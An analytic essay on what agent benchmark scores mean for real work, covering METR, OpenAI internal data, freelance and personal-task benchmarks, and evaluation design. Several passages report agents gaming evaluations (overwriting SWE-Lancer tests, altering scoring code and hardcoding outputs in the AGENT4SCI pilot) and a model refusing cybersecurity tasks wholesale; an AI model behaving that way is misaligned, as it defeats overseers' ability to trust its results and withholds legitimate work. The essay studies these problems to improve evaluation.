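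Scores on FrontierMath passed 90% without any obvious delay, but scores on SWE-bench Verified took six months to rise 6 points, when the calculation predicted two months. Faulty tasks could explain that difference. If agents can't pass the faulty tasks that OpenAI found, the highest possible score is about 84%. Using 84% instead of 100% in the calculation raises the predicted time to about seven months, close to the actual six. This suggests that scores can rise slowly near the end because of flaws in the benchmark as well as limits in the models.

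The best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 83.4%, in an entry from May 1, 2026. A newer model scored 83.1% on June 17. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the curve predicts a gain of only about 3 points in that time and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that high reliability is coming much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle inside the company with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, an agent could go from 50% to 80% on a benchmark in nine months and still take much longer to become that reliable at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

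## From benchmark tasks to real work

An employer who reads that an agent passes half the tasks on a benchmark usually cares about other tasks, such as the company's own work. Applying the score to that work assumes that it resembles the benchmark tasks. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest that it doesn't, at least in AI research, and METR has found similar problems with agents' software patches. But scores from benchmarks and real work are hard to compare because they are often based on different definitions of success.

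### What benchmark tasks leave out

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. METR designs them this way to be fair to both the agents and the people it times.

Requests at work often leave the goal unclear. "Make the signup page less confusing" doesn't define when the page is finished, so part of the job is finding out what the person asking would accept. Much of the necessary information may be in earlier conversations or known only to colleagues. Some benchmarks include a little of this uncertainty. In OSWorld 2.0's expense claim task, the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency, but that is probably easier than working out which of a project's many unstated assumptions need checking.

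Tests also miss some kinds of quality. A program can check whether new code returns the right answer, but it's harder for it to check whether the next developer will understand the code. Feedback on real work can also be slow. A team that picks a bad research direction might not find out for months, while a benchmark run has to be scored soon after it ends.

These omissions probably affect what models learn as well as what benchmarks measure. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful outcomes) has made models better at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kind of task found in benchmarks. METR found in its original time-horizon work that agents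 did worse on messier tasks.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR has twice studied the problem of unchecked quality by comparing algorithmic scoring, where a program checks whether a run succeeded, with holistic scoring, where a person judges whether the result is usable as a whole.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, a moderate score, but none of its patches was ready to merge into the project's code. It often wrote code that worked but came with too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far behind current models.

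A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026, covering agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) According to The Decoder, four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. LeadDev, a site for software managers, reports that the share rejected ranged from half to two thirds depending on the model.

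Maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them patches written by people, without telling them who wrote each patch. Suppose maintainers accept 70% of the human patches and 35% of the agents' passing patches. The agents' acceptance rate is then half the human rate, even though maintainers rejected 65% of the agents' patches. METR's estimate of "roughly half" already adjusts for maintainers' inconsistency.

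On average, maintainers would merge agents' work at a rate 24 points below the automated score, according to a summary on daily.dev. For an agent that scores 50%, that gap would leave about 26% fit to merge. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality. Patches with either of the last two problems are wrong, so the gap partly reflects the same false passes that Yu and colleagues caught with stronger tests. If about 18 in every 100 passing patches are wrong, as in that retest, then perhaps another 30 work but don't meet the maintainers' standards. This split is only rough because the two studies tested different agents.

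METR doesn't interpret the result as a basic limit on what these models can do. Human developers usually get comments on a rejected patch and try again, while the agents had one chance. An agent could probably fix many of the formatting problems if someone pointed them out. Maintainers' ratings also seemed to improve more slowly than benchmark scores, but METR's evidence for that is weaker. Neither study tested a model from 2026.

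### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Open-source issues are real work, but the researchers still chose them for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) instead looks at tasks that its own researchers gave to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

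The averages cover very different kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is misleading because the 75% also includes any tasks an agent completed after a person stepped in.

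An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company judges success. An AI agent called an "agentic classifier" decides whether a task succeeded, and the human working time is an estimate. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If the November figures also exclude them, the true success rate could be quite different. For example, if the classifier couldn't decide on 30% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate on the rest would mean that agents completed between 32% and 62% of all tasks of that length.

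The rise since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI points out that better models and better choices about what to hand over could both explain it. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, with the success rates that OpenAI gives for October:

| Monitoring training runs (79% success) | Inference and serving code (25% success) | Overall success |
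|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 30% |
| 40% of tasks | 60% of tasks | 47% |

The overall figure rises by 17 points although the agents haven't improved at anything. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale. OpenAI's September report found that the use of agents for monitoring runs and technical help had grown notably since January.

Researchers could also have lowered the figure by giving the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI gives separate figures for each task length, which removes much of this effect, but tasks of the same length can still become harder. An increase from 23% to 46% seems too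 large to come only from changes in the mix of tasks, but it is unclear how much of it comes from better agents.

People also tend to delegate work they expect an agent to manage, so the 46% describes only the tasks OpenAI's researchers handed over. The rate for all their two-to-four-hour tasks would probably be lower. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September report.

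### Naam's comparison of internal work and benchmarks

Naam argues that figures like these show that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compares agents' horizon inside OpenAI and Google, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, with the horizon that benchmarks imply. For the best models on September 1, he derives a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark results, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published its data with the Gemini 4 Argon model. When he compares each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for matching models, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

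The 26.7 hours is an estimate that Naam gets by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's time horizons. METR's latest 50% horizons for public models reach 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as in METR's original tests, it would be roughly 5 to 7 hours, or about 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 therefore looks much more credible than 133, though it is still a very large gap.

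The gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's rates for two lengths of task are enough to draw METR's S-shaped curve, if the average task in each band is near the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
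| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied time horizon at 80% success for October is close to Naam's figure. But at 50% success, the internal horizon is a little over two hours, so METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times as long.

This calculation also gives some support to Naam's claim that internal horizons are growing slowly. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. But the 80% result is fragile because it comes from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

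Several differences between the two kinds of data could account for much of the remaining gap.

METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. OpenAI says only that its estimates are the time a human would take. If that means a researcher who knows the company's code, METR's method would assign much longer times to the same tasks. That difference could explain the whole 12-fold gap at 50% success and a good part of the 33-fold gap at 80%.

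**Impossible tasks.** People at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or abandon a request halfway, an objection critics have raised with Naam. A benchmark designer can find and remove such tasks. If they make up 15% of the tasks delegated at work, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the agent's success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's does on METR's tasks, this would make its 80% horizon more than five times shorter.

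**Interventions.** Agents work alone in METR's tests too, but their instructions are complete from the start. A researcher who interrupts an agent to add a forgotten detail may disqualify an otherwise good run. Other measures are more lenient. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so some of that work wouldn't count as a success under OpenAI's rule.

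Some differences may instead lengthen the internal horizons. Researchers can avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, and a classifier may accept work that a careful colleague would reject.

Naam is right that OpenAI's internal data don't support expecting an agent left alone with a day's work to succeed four times in five. A manager at a similar company who wants that success rate should plan to give agents work that takes minutes, at least on a typical mix of tasks. METR's chart may still be right about the tasks it covers. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the comparison mostly leaves out the company whose models may be furthest ahead.

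### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests every agent on the same set of paid projects, which avoids the problem of researchers changing what they delegate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Scale AI says the median project took about 11.5 hours of professional work and was worth $200. The mean value is $600, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total.

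The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result as a whole with one that a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The rate doesn't weight projects by hours or dollars, and it gives no credit for a nearly acceptable video.

The top rate in Scale Labs' first results was 2.5%, or about six projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 16.1%, according to Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026). With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 12% to 21%.

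A rate of 16% is low for a leading model. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, so it should complete about half of software tasks that take 11.5 hours. Missing context probably doesn't explain the difference, because Scale AI chose the freelance projects partly because they were self-contained and had a clear brief. The types of work and the standard of quality seem to matter more. Most of METR's tasks involve software, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to judge how something looks or sounds.

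But progress on these projects has been fast. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in less than a year, which multiplied the odds of success by about 7.5. At the pace and slope that predicted nine months for a rise from 50% to 80%, this would have taken about 13 months. This counts against the idea that agents improve quickly only on tasks that a program can grade.

Results still depend heavily on the choice of projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* compared the early results with an OpenAI benchmark of remote work and found that the two differed dramatically depending on the tasks' content and context. An employer can't learn much from either one about a job that involves different kinds of tasks.

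### Tasks that call for judgment

In its November 2026 update, METR also tested models on work that is hard to score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit what OpenAI's researchers said in interviews. According to The Rundown AI, they criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but also that Codex had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

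It is hard to say how far behind the models are without knowing how many designs from human colleagues METR's staff would have accepted. A count of zero would be much less striking if they would have accepted one in ten than if they would have accepted half. The standard also comes from one organization with its own views about what makes a good evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, who helped build the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him and that much more work is needed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may not last.

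The difference between the two tasks matters for a company deciding what to delegate, because an agent can be very good at writing code for an experiment but bad at choosing which experiment to run.

### When a person can correct the work

A moderate score can also make an agent look less useful than it is. Benchmarks usually give no credit for work that is almost right, but on the job, a person can often finish it.

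In its 2025 study, METR estimated that when the agent's code passed the tests, making it ready to merge would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. An agent with a holistic score of zero could therefore still save time on those tasks, though the developer would first have to identify them.

OpenAI's data suggest that corrections matter even more on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. In October, 35% of such tasks succeeded without intervention. If more than half of the successes still involved one, the total success rate would have been at least 70%. The real figure may be lower, since newer agents probably need less steering, but it could easily be well above 35%.

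How much time a person saves depends on what it costs to check the work and repair it. Suppose an agent scores 50% on 100 tasks that would each take a person two hours. The person spends some time instructing the agent and checking every result, corrects some of the failures in 40 minutes each, and does the rest from scratch:

| Instructing and checking, per task | Failures worth correcting | Working time saved |
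|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 of 50 | 53% |
| 20 minutes | None | 33% |
| 1 hour | 30 of 50 | 20% |
| 1 hour | None | 0% |

An agent that scores 50% can halve the work or save nothing. The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure, but two thirds of the failed runs on Thinkingbox looked complete.

People who use agents every day seem to find them worth using. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. A hypothetical trade is weak evidence of actual productivity, and employees of an AI company may be unusually enthusiastic. Still, the answer suggests that agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone are also of some use on the other 54%.

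Ordinary work can also be easier than the benchmark. Benchmark designers often drop tasks that current models pass, but ordinary work still includes easy requests. A manager can also give an agent only the kinds of work it handles well. At OpenAI, that would mean having agents watch training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and keeping a person closely involved in the inference code.

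## Evaluation designs that give reliable estimates

A manager deciding which work to give an agent needs a reliable estimate of what the agent can do. An estimate is reliable if repeating the evaluation would give much the same result and if the evaluation measures the ability it is meant to measure. An evaluation can meet one of these conditions without the other.

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. The tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach, and it could overwrite the files inside without knowing the password. An agent that replaced every test with one that always passes would get the same score on every run, but that score wouldn't measure its programming ability. Ten flawless tasks with a perfect grader would measure the right ability, but with one run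 each, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 16 points.

### METR's procedure

The steps that METR follows to measure a time horizon deal with both conditions. (METR's description of them predates its November 2026 update.)

METR staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. If the model is open-weight, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and, because most of the tasks are private, keeps no data. They then run the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures that don't reflect the model's ability.

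The final score comes from a separate, larger test set, because tuning on the same tasks would inflate it. Suppose an evaluator tries five scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so the best of the five will average about 56%. On new tasks, the winning scaffold would average 50%.

METR runs the agent six times on each task in the test set, with a limit on tokens and time. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart them because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing.

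Staff then look for errors that could make scores too low or too high. They check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, which are runs that satisfy the grader without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to their scores before METR calculates the horizon.

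The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR can't keep up with every release. When it wrote this description, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Careful runs also can't correct errors in the human times on which the horizon depends, and repeating the evaluation wouldn't reveal those errors because they would be the same each time. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon so that readers can see how well human time predicts difficulty for AI models.

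### A checklist for benchmark designers

METR's checks take place after the runs, but designers can prevent many errors before anyone uses a benchmark. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues used to audit ten benchmarks, has three parts.

The part on task validity has ten items. Designers should clear out old data between tasks, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and ideally provide a program that solves each task, to prove that it can be solved. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs, because an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and success only on difficult tasks may come from a shortcut.

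The 20 items on outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades its runs. If the grader searches an answer for a correct phrase, for example, designers should make sure an agent can't pass by listing every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, they should have evidence of its accuracy and consistency.

The last 13 items on the checklist cover reporting. When a flaw is impractical to remove, designers are supposed to estimate how much it changes the scores.

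Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent extracts data by sending a database a command such as "if the first letter of the password is A, wait five seconds" and timing the reply. The grader checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, the command to wait. An agent could therefore pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

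Another attack makes the web application contact a forbidden server. In trial runs, agents passed this check suspiciously often, and they were able to contact the server directly, without going through the application. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked direct access.

These errors are large enough to turn a low score into a moderate one, so the checklist seems well worth using. But Zhu and colleagues both wrote and applied it, and designers who are new to it might miss more errors.

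### Separating the agent from its score

In October, *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AGENT4SCI, which shows what it takes to keep agents away from the answers. An agent gets a published machine-learning model for a scientific problem, such as forecasting forest carbon, and tries to improve the model's results.

In a pilot study, the agents worked with the original research code and reported their own scores. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported results only on a favorable part of the test data, some changed the program that calculates the score, and others wrote the final outputs directly into the code.

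The team then rebuilt the evaluation. It reproduced each published result, and two reviewers independently checked every task. The agent now sees only training and validation data. A second agent runs the finished model on hidden test data, and a third audits the record of the run for signs of cheating. The auditors flagged no run in the main experiment. This is fairly convincing, because they caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, and auditors built on other companies' models rechecked half of the runs and agreed with them.

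The protocol is laborious to set up. The team screened 497 benchmarks from one conference and found only 10 suitable, and preparing the selected tasks took substantial human work. Long runs also still vary so much that Zhong and colleagues warn against using their averages as a ranking. They also restart a run if the agent saves no usable model, which gives the agent another chance after what may have been its own mistake.

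Elicitation also remains a problem, because a model may score well below what it can achieve with better instructions. Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published results rose from 10.4% to 20.1% when it was given added instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments. The original figure greatly understated the model's capability, even though it accurately measured the agent's performance.

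### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the full log of a run, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Transcripts can show whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or for some other reason.

The UK AI Security Institute analyzed 6,390 transcripts from nine models by two developers. Each model attempted 71 private cybersecurity tasks ten times each, and each developer's newest model solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Researchers first read a sample of failed runs on ten tasks. They then measured the length and makeup of all the transcripts, and finally used keywords and a language model to search for particular problems.

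Refusal was the clearest problem. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labeled B4 ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." B4 usually sent this refusal through the answer-submission tool, so the grader marked each one as a wrong answer. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

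Suppose a model passes 35% of its runs and refuses another 30%, so it passes half of the runs it attempts. Without the refusals, its score could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the refused runs it would have passed. A customer would reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but someone assessing the risk of misuse shouldn't, because an attacker might find a way around it.

One of the two models that solved 55% of the tasks also had usage-policy warnings in 31% of its transcripts, so its score may understate its ability. A warning doesn't necessarily end a run, though, and the effect on the score is unknown.

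If the scaffold is broken, the transcript will contain error messages or few tool results. The institute found that every model could use every tool and that almost no tool calls failed because of bad formatting. But two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the researchers had set it to "high", which suggests that the setting wasn't working as intended.

Three models often stopped using tools partway through a task and instead wrote long messages asking for help or declaring the task impossible. They might have run out of ideas, or the scaffold might have done a poor job of prompting them to continue. To find out, researchers would have to change the instructions and run the task again, which this study didn't do.

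Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If all of them were that long, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read them, so a full review has to rely on software. The institute treated its language model's labels as accurate and reported no check against human readers. Still, reading a small sample of failures was enough to reveal B4's refusals, and most evaluators could do the same.

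### Private tasks and new tasks

Transcripts are less useful for detecting memorization, because a model that remembers the answer can appear to have solved the task very efficiently. Evaluators can prevent memorization by keeping tasks private or by writing new ones after the model's training cutoff. LiveCodeBench, for instance, records the date of each programming problem, so evaluators can select those published after the cutoff.

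Ganhotra cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks. It found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of this gap may exist because common problems are also easier, but memorization probably explains a good part of it.

Neither approach stops a company from training its model on similar tasks. New tasks also stop being new once designers publish them, and evaluators have to run earlier models on the new test before they can compare scores. Private tasks can stay in use for longer, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. Company benchmarks are an extreme case. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but didn't disclose what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it.

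Designers can compromise by publishing some tasks and keeping the rest private. Readers can then inspect examples, and a model that does much better on the public tasks may have memorized them. Comparing the two scores is a weak test of memorization when the benchmark is small. With 20 public tasks, 80 private ones and one run of each, a model scoring about 60% would need a gap of roughly 24 points between the two scores for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

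### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should publish scores without an audit trail. He describes an engineering director who sees a model advertised with "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it. The director doesn't know about the benchmark's flaws or that OpenAI has stopped supporting the benchmark.

The audit trail would accompany the score wherever it appears. It would describe the known faults, the measures against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. He wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

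Companies already disclose some of this in footnotes. The announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions that Anthropic's checks flagged possible memorization on some SWE-bench problems. But a warning this general doesn't let a reader correct the score.

An audit trail can conflict with keeping tasks private, because a detailed description of a faulty test may reveal the answer. Designers of private benchmarks can still publish how many tasks reviewers rejected and how often the grader's scores matched human judgments. An outside auditor could check the details that stay private.

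### What each design costs

| Design | Error it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and test sets | Scores inflated by tuning on the test tasks | Extra tasks and set-up time | Whether a better scaffold exists |
| Several runs per task | Luck in single runs | More computing | Luck in the choice of tasks |
| Checklist | Faulty tasks and graders | Expert time before release | Faults the designers overlook |
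| Hidden test data and a separate auditor | Cheating by the agent | Rebuilding each task | Poor elicitation |
| Reading transcripts | Refusals and tool faults mistaken for inability | Staff time or imperfect software | Whether different instructions would help |
| Private or new tasks | Memorized answers | Less openness, or scores that can't be compared with older ones | Training on similar tasks |
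| Audit trail | Misreading of known flaws | Time to document and disclose them | Flaws that no audit found |

An evaluator with little money should probably start by reading some failed runs, which can show that the grader was broken, or that the agent refused the task or ran out of budget. Paying for more runs first is a poor use of the money, because it makes a wrong score look more precise. The evaluator should also read some successful runs to catch false passes.

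### ShellBench and its six in ten

The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released ShellBench in November 2026. It is a good test case because its best scores are moderate and its publishers report them in detail. It has 100 everyday tasks, modeled on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. In each task, the agent gets a short request and a folder of emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some of them outdated or contradictory.

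When ShellBench launched, Koc (2026) reported in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that even the best models completed only about six in ten tasks. The December version of the paper, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra leads with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%.

| | Reported | Missing |
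|---|---|---|
| Runs | Three attempts per task at each of three effort settings, in five scaffolds for all but one model | A record of retries and technical failures |
| Budget | Effort settings and estimated cost per attempt | Limits on tokens and time |
| Grading | Every requirement must pass; a language model judges 90 tasks and code tests judge 10 | Human verdicts on whole tasks |
| Human reference | Four people reviewed each task, in addition to its author | People's success rates and working times |
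| Openness | 20 tasks chosen for public release | The other 80 tasks |

The score is very repeatable on these 100 tasks. Within each scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's results varied between rounds of attempts by a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 2.5 points. A different set of 100 similar tasks could change the score more. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time. If $p$ is its chance of success on a task, these rates give the average of $p^2$:

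$$\overline{p^2} = \frac{3(0.625)-0.751+0.488}{3} \approx 0.537$$

The variance of $p$ between tasks is then $0.537-0.625^2$, or about 0.147. With 100 tasks, the standard error is at most about 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 70%. The three leading models are only 1.1 points apart, so their order means little.

The headline figure also averages over settings that a user might never choose. GPT-6.2 Astra averages 58.8%, but its score ranges from 50.5% at the lowest effort setting to 66.4% at the highest. With the Pi scaffold and the highest effort setting, it reaches 70.0%. Part of that score is probably luck, because it is the best of 282 combinations of model, scaffold and effort. Still, it suggests that a user who picks good settings can expect a score somewhat above 60%.

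The missing record of technical failures makes some models' scores hard to interpret. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.6% in Pi and 54.1% in Claude Code, compared with 60.0% to 63.7% in the other three scaffolds. About 13% of its attempts in Pi and Claude Code failed every requirement, compared with at most 1.3% in the others. Koc and colleagues treat failing every requirement as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Excluding those attempts raises the two low scores to about 63% and 62%, and the difference disappears. The published figures can't show whether the model, the scaffold or a technical fault caused these failures, but transcripts might.

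Grading is the largest source of uncertainty. Koc and colleagues had people grade 290 individual requirements without seeing the judge's verdicts. The human graders agreed with 186 of the judge's 198 passes (94%) and 64 of its 80 fails. That is good accuracy for a single requirement, but a typical task has about eight. If the judge's errors were independent, only about 61% of the runs it passed would meet all eight requirements. The true share should be higher because errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous requirements, and runs the judge wrongly failed would offset some of the wrongly passed ones. The net effect is unknown without human verdicts on whole tasks. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the three leading models, and the published comparison doesn't show whether it grades its own work more leniently.

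Under the all-or-nothing rule, an agent can fail a task even when its main answer is right. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits four people's budgets, schedules and allergies, and name the files behind the decision. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. In 518 attempts, the only mistake was not naming all the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would rise from 26% to 87%. The user asked for the files, so these are real failures to follow instructions, but most users would still have got a good recommendation. Of the 100 tasks, 77 require the agent to name sources.

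ShellBench's tasks represent personal errands, and it doesn't test whether the results carry over to office work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the results as evidence of how agents perform in companies. GPT-6 Astra's pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, is 75%, and its pass^3, the share solved in all three, is 49%. The article mistakenly describes the difference as a drop in accuracy when the test was repeated.

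On personal tasks like those in ShellBench, the leading models satisfy every listed requirement in roughly six of ten attempts, as judged mostly by another language model. The score doesn't measure how far they are from human performance, since a careful person might also forget to name a file. A user who only wants the right restaurant can expect better results than the score suggests, but one who needs every source documented should check the answer before relying on it.
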